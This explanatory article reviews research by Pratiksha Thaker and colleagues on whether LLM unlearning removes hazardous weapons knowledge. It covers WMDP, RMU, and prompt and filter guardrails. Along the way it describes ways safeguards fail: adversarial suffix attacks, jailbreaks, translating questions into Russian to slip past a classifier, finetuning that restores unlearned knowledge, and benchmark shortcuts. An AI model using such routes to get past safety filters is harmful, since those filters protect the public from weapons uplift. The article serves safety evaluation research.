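# Pratiksha Thaker on what unlearning can and cannot guarantee for hazardous knowledge in language models

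## Machine unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen training data or knowledge. The field began with privacy. When someone withdraws permission to use their records, a company must remove both the records and their effect on its models. Researchers have since applied unlearning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hoping to remove knowledge that could help a person build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked, because a model can stop giving an answer while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, still hold the information needed to produce it.

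Pratiksha Thaker has worked on that problem as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, after a doctorate in computer systems at Stanford. Thaker's papers cover privacy, unlearning and membership inference (working out whether a given record was in a model's training data). Thaker wrote the unlearning papers with Shengyuan Hu, Yash Maurya, Neil Kale, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Virginia Smith, all at Carnegie Mellon, and the positions in them are the group's.

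### From deletion requests to a definition

*Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an overview of the field, traces the early research to Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy regulation, which gives people a "right to be forgotten". Google could comply by removing links from its search index, but a neural network has no separate entry to remove for each training example, because every example changes the same weights.

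*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million participants. The email notified one of the team that some participants had withdrawn their data. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the Biobank's records. Ginart, Guan and colleagues proposed that to comply with a withdrawal, a model should end up as if it had never been trained on the deleted record.

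The formal version needs a little notation, here close to that of *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Write $D$ for the training data, $D_f$ for the part to delete (the forget set) and $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ for the remainder (the retain set). A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ turns data into a model. An unlearning algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ takes the trained model, the data and the forget set, and returns a new model. Unlearning is exact if, for every forget set,

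$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D, D_f) \stackrel{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(D_r).$$

The $d$ stands for equality in distribution. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and requiring identical weights would make no sense. The definition instead requires that unlearning produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the forget set would.

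Retraining from scratch always satisfies this, so the only difficulty is the computation it takes. Simple models allow shortcuts. Ginart and colleagues developed two algorithms for k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups around computed centers. One rounds each center to a grid and retrains only when deleting a point would move a rounded center, which usually doesn't happen when the group is large. Across six datasets, the two algorithms made deletion more than 100 times as efficient on average. Another exact method splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one small model.

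Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) gives the usual definition, which has two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every forget set and every set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D, D_f) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_r) \in O] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_r) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D, D_f) \in O] + \delta.$$

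For any property of a model, unlearning and retraining must produce models with that property at nearly the same rate. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits the ratio between the two rates, and $\delta$ allows a small additional gap. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.01, and 10% of retrained models have some property. Then between about 8.1% and 12.1% of unlearned models must have it. When both parameters are zero, the definition becomes the exact one. Its form comes from differential privacy, a standard for limiting what a published result can reveal about any one person's data. The assurance is similar in that an adversary who examines the unlearned model can infer little more than they could from a retrained model.

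### Why language models escape the check

For a large language model, almost nobody can make the comparison these definitions call for. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) write in *Position* that the training data is often inaccessible and that retraining would be very expensive even for someone who had it. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, a later paper that Thaker co-authored, add that it may be impossible to trace a model's behavior to particular data points. This matters for hazardous knowledge because a model may have learned about virology from textbooks, journal abstracts and forum posts that nobody has listed, whereas a Biobank participant's records have an identifier.

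Even with the money and data to retrain, one retrained model would not be enough to test whether the definition is met, because the definition compares two distributions and that model is a single draw from one of them. Language models also go through several stages of training, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence* reports that the order of those stages affects how a model responds to unlearning. Most unlearning algorithms have no access to that order, so they cannot guarantee a match with retraining.

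The methods used on language models are approximate in a looser sense than the formula suggests. They usually finetune the model, meaning they train it further, to push it away from the unwanted material. Their values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are generally unknown, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the paper on the first NeurIPS unlearning competition. Thaker and colleagues also note that the field has not agreed on a formal definition of unlearning for language models.

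In an unlearning benchmark, the forget set is a list of questions that the model should no longer be able to answer, and the retain set is a list that it should answer as well as before. Hu and colleagues state the usual expectation that an unlearned model should do no better than random guessing on multiple-choice questions from the forget set. This target differs from the one in the definition. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that a retrained model may get some forget-set examples right by generalizing from the remaining data, in which case a properly unlearned model should get them right too. That is acceptable for a privacy request but not for a weapons question, where the aim is to remove a capability, whatever data it came from.

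### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the main benchmark for unlearning hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced it, with contributors from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, SecureBio and about twenty other institutions. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores 25%.

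Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and then asked what the attacker would need to know at each step. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

Publishing a test of weapons knowledge could spread that knowledge, so WMDP measures it by proxy. Its questions cover knowledge that precedes the dangerous material, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. The team removed questions that experts flagged as too hazardous. For biology and chemistry, two more specialists reviewed each question for sensitive content, and lawyers advised on compliance with US export controls.

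Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. A model's accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones in the same format, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge can be drawn out in other ways.

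To measure what a model retains after unlearning, Li and colleagues relied mostly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge that also has four options per question. They looked at the overall score and at scores in the subjects closest to the hazardous ones, such as college biology and virology. They also used MT-Bench to check whether the model could still hold a conversation.

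### How RMU works

The same paper introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which feed into the next layer. RMU is designed to disrupt these activations when the text is hazardous and preserve them otherwise.

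The method starts with two copies of the model, one frozen as a reference and one to be trained. The experimenter picks a fairly early layer (the seventh, for the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B) and draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length one that stays fixed throughout training. Each training step adjusts the weights using a hazardous text and an ordinary one together.

On hazardous text, RMU penalizes the distance between the activations of the model in training, $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ for a token $t$, and a multiple $c$ of the random direction:

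$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \text{average of } \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2.$$

Reducing this loss drags the activations toward a large vector with no meaning, which the later layers have trouble processing. On ordinary text, RMU penalizes any departure from the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \text{average of } \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2.$$

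The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight given to ordinary text. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set $c$ to 6.5 and $\alpha$ to 1,200. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, the method alternates training steps between them.

The hazardous biology text consisted of the research papers from which the experts had drawn WMDP questions. RMU never trains on the questions, so a fall in the score must come from some generalization. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but the method worked better when the two kinds of text had little in common, because the model tended to relearn from similar material what it had just unlearned.

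An earlier version of the method steered activations toward those of a novice in the subject. When the team analyzed it, they found that its effect depended only on the size of the activations, so a random direction would work too. The score therefore falls because the activations are disrupted. Neither loss refers to a model trained without the hazardous papers, and Li and colleagues report no such model for comparison.

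### The published scores

Li and colleagues report these results for Zephyr-7B. All figures are percentages except MT-Bench.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |
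| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 |

Biology accuracy fell from 38.7 to 6.2 points above chance, while the overall MMLU score fell by one point. The three older methods in the comparison did much worse. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, only reduced biology accuracy to 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by about seven points.

However, accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell to chance level. These are ordinary academic questions, so RMU removed legitimate knowledge along with the hazardous kind. The drop is hard to see in the overall MMLU score because virology is a small part of the test. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute it partly to the use of Wikipedia text, which does little to mark the boundary between harmless and hazardous virology.

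The WMDP researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry, so scores on the chemistry questions did not change. They thought the questions were useful for measuring hazard but doubted that unlearning the subject would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities.

The WMDP paper also reports two tests for knowledge that the benchmark scores might miss. One trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the unlearned model's internal activations, and it did only slightly better than chance at every layer. The other used an automated attack that searches for a string of text to append to a prompt until the model complies. On a larger model, Yi-34B, the attack made the original comply in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. These results are some evidence that the knowledge was removed, but a linear probe detects only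 knowledge in a simple form, and the attack covered just two prompts.

However, when the team applied unlearning to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, and then finetuned it on the hazardous cybersecurity text, its score recovered. That text contains the material the model was meant to forget, so the model may have learned it anew. Still, Li and colleagues allow that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it alters only three layers. They exclude finetuning after unlearning from their threat model, or assumptions about what an adversary can do. They have in mind a company that keeps the weights private and can apply unlearning just before deploying the model.

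They also warn in their paper that relying on WMDP alone may give "a false sense of model safety". Multiple-choice questions can miss dangers that appear only over a longer task, and a fixed set of questions cannot keep up with new threats.

A low WMDP score does not by itself show that the hazardous knowledge is gone. With a biology score of 31.2%, the model's weights may have lost the knowledge, or they may still hold it in a form that the disrupted layers fail to pass on. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) showed in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that a developer can even get a low score by putting a filter around the model, without changing the weights.

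## March 2024: simple filters compared with unlearning

Thaker and colleagues posted the guardrail paper in March 2024, the same month that WMDP appeared. They use "guardrail" to mean any measure placed around a model that doesn't change its weights: an instruction added before the user's question, a filter on incoming questions, or a filter on outgoing answers. They concede that none of these counts as unlearning under the formal definitions. But they claim that guardrails achieve results "comparable to finetuning" on three popular benchmarks, and that researchers should therefore try them before crediting a method that takes more compute.

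*I'm Not Familiar with the Name Harry Potter*, a shorter workshop version by Thaker, Maurya and Smith (2024), dealt with prompting alone. The title refers to an earlier project in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich finetuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to forget the Harry Potter books. Thaker and colleagues instead told the model to answer as if it had never known about the series. GPT-4 graded its answers to 300 questions for familiarity with the books. The instruction halved the score, though 20 steps of finetuning lowered it further.

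Some answers in the full paper show how shallow this kind of forgetting can be. When asked about a potion that makes the drinker look like someone else, Llama-2 wrote that it wasn't sure it had ever heard of such a thing, then named Polyjuice Potion and explained what it does. The instruction also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test unrelated to Harry Potter, from 57.7% to 18.9%.

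### Two guardrails for WMDP

For WMDP, the simpler guardrail is a one-sentence instruction placed before every question: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." It relies on the model being tested to determine whether each question meets that condition.

The other guardrail uses a second model, Llama-2-7B, to screen each question in two steps. The system first prompts this model to check whether the question contains topics such as biology and computer science. If not, the question goes to the main model unchanged. If so, the system uses a second prompt to check whether the question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. Questions that pass also go to the main model unchanged. For the rest, the system adds the instruction "Give a random incorrect answer" before sending them. Without the first step, the filter would reject a harmless history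 question because it doesn't belong in a biology exam.

Thaker and colleagues filtered answers rather than questions on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget invented authors. A simple search for the authors' names blocked 92% to 100% of the answers it was meant to block and no others, because nearly every question names the one author it concerns.

Filtering the model's output can't work on WMDP because each answer is a single letter. A "B" looks the same whether the question was about anthrax or photosynthesis, so the filter has to check the question. This limitation comes from the test format. A real user asking for help would get sentences back, and a filter could check those.

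The second step also screens for how difficult a question is rather than whether it is dangerous. Thaker and colleagues explain that it works because WMDP questions are at expert level and the MMLU questions mostly aren't. Outside the benchmark, such a filter could block a harmless question from a graduate student and pass a dangerous one phrased like a college exam question.

### How comparable the results are

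Thaker and colleagues compared their guardrails' scores with those Li and colleagues published for the original model and RMU. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages.

| Test | Original model | RMU | Prompting | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.8 | 37.4 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 39.0 | 35.3 |
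| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 46.1 | 56.6 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 6.81 | 6.48 |

On biology, RMU eliminated 84% of the original model's margin above chance, while the filter eliminated 42%. The gap on cybersecurity is similar. The filter leads by about ten points on chemistry, but that isn't evidence that filtering works better than RMU, because Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry.

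It is fair to call the filter "comparable" to some of the older methods. SSD, which weakens selected weights, left biology accuracy at 50.2% and cut the overall MMLU score to 40.7%. The filter reduced biology accuracy further and kept the overall score higher.

The filter's main advantage is that it preserves more of the model's other knowledge. It lowered the virology score by about four points and the computer security score by one, while RMU lowered virology to chance and computer security by twenty points. Prompting was much less selective and lowered the overall MMLU score by twelve points. Thaker and colleagues treat the WMDP prompt as a quick check on the benchmark, not as a realistic competitor.

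A model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25% by guessing, but one that always follows the guardrail's instruction to answer incorrectly would score 0%, which requires identifying the right answer. A score far below chance would therefore be evidence that the model still has the knowledge. The filter's 47.5% doesn't show this because it averages the questions the filter missed, which the model answered as accurately as before, with the questions the filter caught. If the model always followed the instruction, and the caught questions were of average difficulty, the filter caught only about a quarter of the biology set. If the model sometimes gave the right answer anyway, the filter caught more.

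Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, later directly measured how often the filter catches hazardous questions, using the same two prompts with newer models. With Qwen3-14B, the filter flagged 47.0% of WMDP biology questions and wrongly flagged 28.4% of MMLU questions. With Llama-3-8B, the figures were 39.5% and 14.5%. A more capable filter model didn't fix these errors, at least with these prompts.

### Why output scores cannot show removal

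A filter lowers a model's WMDP score without removing any knowledge from its weights. A test based only on outputs therefore can't distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it. Thaker and colleagues point out that most unlearning benchmarks at the time tested only outputs.

Their own filter only partly supported the point, since RMU still had the better biology score. Pan and Wang have stronger evidence. Their system sorts the material to be forgotten into topics, uses a language model to write a refusal rule for each, and checks incoming questions against the nearest rules. On Qwen3-14B, it cut biology accuracy from 79.6% to 27.1%, close to chance, while MMLU fell only from 74.7% to 73.1%. With RMU, the same model scored 46.1% on biology and 59.9% on MMLU.

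The comparison favors the filter, because Pan and Wang appear to have derived its rules from the benchmark's questions, and because they applied RMU in successive rounds that included chemistry, unlike Li and colleagues. Still, by benchmark score, the filtered model, whose weights are unchanged, looks better unlearned than the one RMU altered. Pan and Wang state that the knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone able to switch off the filter would have the original model back.

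A high WMDP score after unlearning does show that the knowledge is still available. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly says that current benchmarks can confirm that unlearning failed but can't certify that it succeeded. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) adds that output scores remain useful for measuring what leaks to someone who sees only outputs.

Scoring by outputs also affects which methods researchers develop. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that methods designed to block answers have an advantage because they optimize what the benchmark measures. They classify WMDP as a test of capability suppression and would reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a model retrained without the data. Suppression isn't necessarily a lesser aim, though. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) treats removal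 and suppression as different goals with different drawbacks, and either may suit a given legal or policy setting. Suppression may be enough for a company that serves a chatbot, provided the company doesn't report it as removal.

Thaker and colleagues ask for metrics that can distinguish guardrails from finetuning, and suggest evaluating properties of the weights directly. A useful metric has to detect knowledge that remains in the model, as Li and colleagues tried to do with their linear probe. Detecting a change in the weights would not be enough, because RMU changes them and may still leave the knowledge in place.

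Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, developed a more elaborate test of this kind. It needs three models: a full model trained on everything, a retain model trained without the forget set, and the unlearned model. The full model processes a forget-set question together with its answer, but at one layer the experimenter overwrites its activations with the retain model's. Those activations lack the forgotten knowledge, so the probability that the full model gives to the right answer drops. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with activations from the unlearned model. If $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ are the two drops in log-probability, the score for that layer is

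$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_{\text{ret}}}, \text{ limited to the range from 0 to 1.}$$

The score is 1 if the unlearned model's activations are no more useful for recovering the answer than those of a model that never saw the data, and 0 if the full model can still recover the answer from the unlearned model's activations. The overall score is an average across layers, with more weight on those where $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ is large and none on those where it is negligible.

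In one example, the right answer was "historical fiction" and the unlearning method had trained the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". At layer 13 the drops were 1.299 and 0.299, which gives a score of 0.23. The overall score was 0.209, so the model still had most of the knowledge despite being trained to refuse. A model with only a filter added would score 0, because a filter leaves the full model's activations unchanged.

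Lee and colleagues checked the metric on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.971, against 0.947 for the best output-based metric. They tested it only on TOFU. The calibrated score also requires a retain model, which the developer of a large language model will rarely have for hazardous biology. Without one, the method can still rank unlearned models, but it can't show how close any of them is to complete removal.

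### The user the guardrails assume

Whether suppression is good enough depends on what an adversary can do. Thaker and colleagues assume a user who can query the current model through an API but cannot access its weights or any earlier version. They also assume the user is "honest but curious", meaning someone who asks ordinary questions about the forgotten material but does not craft prompts to break the safeguards or adapt questions to previous answers. Such a user sees only outputs, so a filter and a finetuned model that produce the same outputs protect equally well.

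That is a sensible model of many privacy cases, but it excludes the malicious user that Li and colleagues designed WMDP around. They argue for unlearning on the grounds that such a user may get past a model's refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat safeguards, but can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. The guardrail experiments didn't test that argument, because nobody in them tried to break the guardrails. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that prompt-based methods may be more vulnerable to jailbreaks, since the data is still in the parameters.

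They cite studies that recovered supposedly forgotten material from finetuned models and others that defeated filters with adversarial inputs. They conclude that neither approach has been shown to be robust, so they don't accept that finetuning is the safer choice.

Later tests of filters had mixed results. On TOFU, Pan and Wang found that their rule-based filter still refused at least 94% of forget-set questions under two standard jailbreaks. A trained classifier adapted from the guardrail paper caught every question in the smallest forget set, but only 20% when Pan and Wang translated the questions into Russian. That failure matters even under the milder threat model, because an honest user might well write in Russian.

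If a model's weights are public, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. Thaker and colleagues write that unlearning for privacy may also be moot if an earlier version is already public, since nobody can withdraw the data from released copies. In a footnote, they suggest that an earlier release may matter less when the aim is to limit knowledge of harmful subjects, because application developers have a stronger incentive to move to the updated model, to protect their users and perhaps to avoid liability.

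This reasoning works when the user is the person at risk. A company that runs a homework helper on an open model has good reason to switch to a version that knows less about explosives. With weapons, the user may be a danger to others. Someone who wants help with a pathogen has no reason to install the update and can keep the old files indefinitely. The incentives of responsible developers don't affect that person, so in this respect hazardous knowledge is no easier to withdraw than private data.

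Unlearning can help against such a user only if the developer applies it before the first release. Li and colleagues propose doing this for open models, so that nobody can misuse them straight after download. They add that unlearning on WMDP does not address an adversary who trains the released model to relearn the removed knowledge.

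## October 2024 to April 2025: the case against trusting unlearning benchmarks

Seven months after the guardrail paper, the Carnegie Mellon group posted a broader criticism, *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. They revised it in April 2025 and published it at that year's IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Thaker and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks are a limited measure of progress at best and "actively misleading" at worst. The guardrail experiments had shown that a filter can lower a score. For the new paper, the group made small changes to the test questions and used them to test methods that other researchers had reported as successful.

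Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from 2024, listed in the public repository Awesome LLM Unlearning, to see how much the field relied on such tests. Of these, 82% used separate forget and retain questions. Almost half of the 72 papers used one of five benchmarks, and those papers drew over 80% of the citations. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. The team concedes that the repository may not be representative. It also cites four papers that evaluated unlearning only on WMDP, despite the WMDP paper's warning against doing so.

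### Questions that touch both sets

Thaker and colleagues deliberately chose a weak test. It assumes a user who asks natural questions in English on the benchmark's own subject, without jailbreaks, strings of odd characters or access to the weights. They think stronger attacks are worth trying once an unlearning method passes this test.

On TOFU, they joined two questions in one prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. In one example, a model retrained without the forgotten author made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, which is what unlearning should reproduce. A model finetuned to prefer refusals replied only that it wasn't sure it could help. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO) uses a classifier to spot forget-set questions and scrambles them before the model processes them, but the classifier missed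 this prompt and the model gave both names. More often, both methods refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent, an older method that reverses ordinary training on the forget set, answered the retain question about equally well with or without the forget question, but its answers were already worse.

WMDP needed a different change because its questions are multiple choice. Thaker and colleagues took harmless MMLU questions, picked one wrong option at random and replaced it with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the hazardous biology papers. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been right. The correct answer stayed in place, so the change should not have hurt a model that knew the answer. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out as the answer to an unrelated question.

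RMU's accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology, which left it close to chance. These must be percentage points, since RMU started at about 57% on MMLU. The group also tried RMU with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training and is meant to help it withstand attacks. This version did worse than chance in every category.

RMU's design suggests an explanation. RMU trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its processing, and a single virus name may be enough to trigger that disruption and make the model lose the rest of the question. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis consistent with this, which attributes much of RMU's effect to noise that enters the activations when the model detects a hazardous context, rather than to any loss of knowledge.

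The swap test is good evidence that RMU damages harmless use more than its published MMLU score suggests. Someone revising for a virology exam, for example, would run into the trigger words constantly. But the test isn't evidence that hazardous knowledge remains in the model. None of the altered questions tests that knowledge, and a model that had lost it could still perform badly when a trigger word appears.

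One objection is that every language model is sensitive to wording, unlearned or not. Thaker and colleagues agree that general benchmarks have this problem, but they used the original model as a control. The same change that ruined RMU's score tended to improve the original model's, so they argue that the unlearning must have introduced the weakness.

Some unlearning methods don't have this weakness. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) repeated the test for BLUR with more methods and with a list of terms from the WMDP papers instead of a single term. In the table below, NPO is negative preference optimization, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, and "KL" marks a version that penalizes departures from the original model's predictions on retain-set text. The figures are MMLU accuracy in percent.

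| Method | Original questions | One wrong option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 61.01 | 49.67 |
| Gradient ascent | 57.82 | 58.45 |
| NPO | 57.45 | 56.81 |
| NPO with KL | 57.61 | 59.46 |
| SCRUB | 59.61 | 60.23 |

RMU lost 11 points, while NPO lost less than one and the other three improved slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that these other methods directly lower the probability of hazardous terms, which makes the model less likely to choose the inserted option. The keyword reaction therefore looks like a fault of RMU and similar methods.

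It is less clear why RMU fell by 11 points here and 28 in the earlier test. "SARS-CoV-2" may be a stronger trigger than the average term on the longer list. The two teams also seem to have scored MMLU differently, since RMU's starting score of 61% in BLUR is higher than the 58.1% that Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr-7B before unlearning.

### High scores from the wrong cues

ECO's developers reported state-of-the-art results on WMDP. The benchmark comes with a collection of papers to unlearn from, but they ignored it and trained their classifier on the test questions. Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier perfectly separated the WMDP questions from the MMLU questions in the retain set by relying on the word "college". The testing software puts a heading before each question to name its topic. The MMLU topics were generally something like "college biology", while the WMDP headings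 never included the word. When the researchers removed the headings, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 37%, worse than random guessing.

Thaker and coauthors note that this applies to the first version of the ECO paper and say they don't mean to single it out. But it is the clearest case in the position paper of a benchmark score that doesn't measure hazardous knowledge, because real users don't type a heading containing the word "college" before asking about a pathogen.

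Thaker and colleagues then built their own classifier on Llama-2-7B. When they trained it on the papers supplied with WMDP, it recognized WMDP questions no better than chance, probably because scraped articles look nothing like multiple-choice questions. So they trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. With this classifier, accuracy on the held-out biology questions was 31.7%, against 31.2% for RMU on the full set. The classifier did worse than RMU on cybersecurity (39.8% against 28.2%, where lower is better) and on MMLU overall (54.1% against 57.1%, where higher is better), but it kept virology at 49.4%, where RMU had fallen to chance.

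This result is stronger than that of the March 2024 prompted filter, which left biology at 47.5%. But it required access to the test questions, so Thaker and colleagues report it "with caution". They suggest that a company could train such a classifier on real user queries after deployment. However, the first attempt failed to generalize from biology papers to biology questions, so a classifier trained on multiple-choice questions may not generalize to the way an attacker would write.

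They found similar shortcuts elsewhere. Two papers claimed successful unlearning based on the same questions used in training, even though their dataset of harmful and harmless replies, PKU-SafeRLHF, provides held-out test questions. Thaker and colleagues also cite a finding that the model Eldan and Russinovich had finetuned to forget Harry Potter still answered multiple-choice questions about the books accurately. Its training had used sentence completions.

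### Unlearning, censorship and alignment

Thaker and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to using one word for different tasks. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific points in the training data. When the target is a harmful topic, or material that may or may not have been in the training data, they recommend the terms "censorship" or "alignment". They want to make clear what a new method is supposed to achieve, not to discourage such work.

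By this standard, WMDP is a test of censorship. Its developers supply papers to unlearn from, but nobody knows whether a given model was trained on them, and the aim is to remove an ability. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* takes a similar view, arguing that methods that suppress outputs have more in common with alignment than with unlearning. The choice of words matters in practice. The paper quotes a statement that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities" from the interim scientific report for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. A minister who read that report could reasonably have thought this meant deletion.

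Under the narrow definition, even perfect unlearning doesn't guarantee that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a developer deletes every paper in WMDP's biology collection and retrains from scratch. This is exact unlearning, the best possible result under the formal definition. But the new model has still learned from ordinary biology textbooks, and it may be able to work out some of what the papers contained. Retraining would probably make dangerous answers less likely, particularly where they depend on details nobody could guess, but how much less likely has to be measured.

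In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that a developer who wants to keep a model off a subject will need content filters even after exact unlearning. Suppose a model knows that a cat has certain ears, eyes and a tail, and that a tiger is a big, striped cat. Even if the developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognize a zebra, so a user can describe a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about it as before. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, but don't measure how often it happens. It should matter more as models get better at reasoning from what a user gives them.

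The developers of the image generator CommonCanvas trained it only on images with Creative Commons licenses, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the licensed images include people's own photographs, some apparently from Disney World. In biology, the equivalent would be a review article that summarizes a paper deleted from the training data. A developer could delete the review too, and then the textbook chapter that draws on it, but at some point the model stops being useful for biology. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* makes this point about chemistry: a high school curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and few people would want a model with no knowledge of high school chemistry.

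A model can also behave safely without resembling a retrained one. In the TOFU experiment, the retrained model invented an answer about the forgotten author. A model that said "I can't answer that" would not have matched it well, but if the question had been about a pathogen, most people would prefer the refusal. Thaker and colleagues say it is still unclear which response is better in general. Hu and colleagues add that a stock refusal may itself leak information about what the developer removed. This is a serious problem when the developer needs to hide that a particular person's records were in the data. It matters less for weapons, since it is no secret that developers want to withhold that subject, although an attacker can still take a refusal as a hint that a line of questioning is promising.

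Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, though data protection law may require removal. They classify RMU as a suppression method, although Li and colleagues introduced it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge.

Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression. Thaker and colleagues' position paper sorts tasks by whether the target is a set of training examples or a topic. Because it uses only the second distinction, its term "censorship" would not separate a filter that blocks questions about smallpox from a model that knows nothing about smallpox.

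Topics also lack clear boundaries. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned how to make and use bioweapons, and a user who asks, "Is Botox (botulinum toxin) an appropriate treatment for migraines?" The question seems to belong in the retain set because Botox is an established medicine, but it arguably belongs in the forget set because botulinum toxin can also be used as a weapon. They don't think it is clear how a good unlearned model should reply.

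When the target is a topic rather than specified training data, someone has to decide what the model should answer, because there is no retrained model's output to use as a reference. The same uncertainty affects how to interpret the drop in RMU's virology score. MMLU counts any drop as damage, but if its virology questions depend on the material the model was meant to lose, successful unlearning should lower the score, and a method that preserved it would have failed.

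### Threat models and proofs

Thaker and colleagues found that most unlearning papers never state a threat model, and they list four things one should cover. The first is what kind of questions the adversary asks: ordinary questions, the worst natural ones they can think of, or arbitrary strings. The second is whether the adversary can download the weights and finetune them. The third, for an adversary who only has an API, is whether it returns probabilities or just text, whether it gives the same reply each time, and how many questions it allows. A threat model should also cover access over time, because an adversary who kept a copy of the model from before unlearning can compare the two versions to find out what the developer removed.

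Perhaps their most useful remark for hazardous knowledge is that a clear assumption can still be unrealistic. A company can keep its model's weights private, but it has much less control over what people type. A method that works only against non-adversarial questions is therefore hard to defend as protection against someone who wants a weapon.

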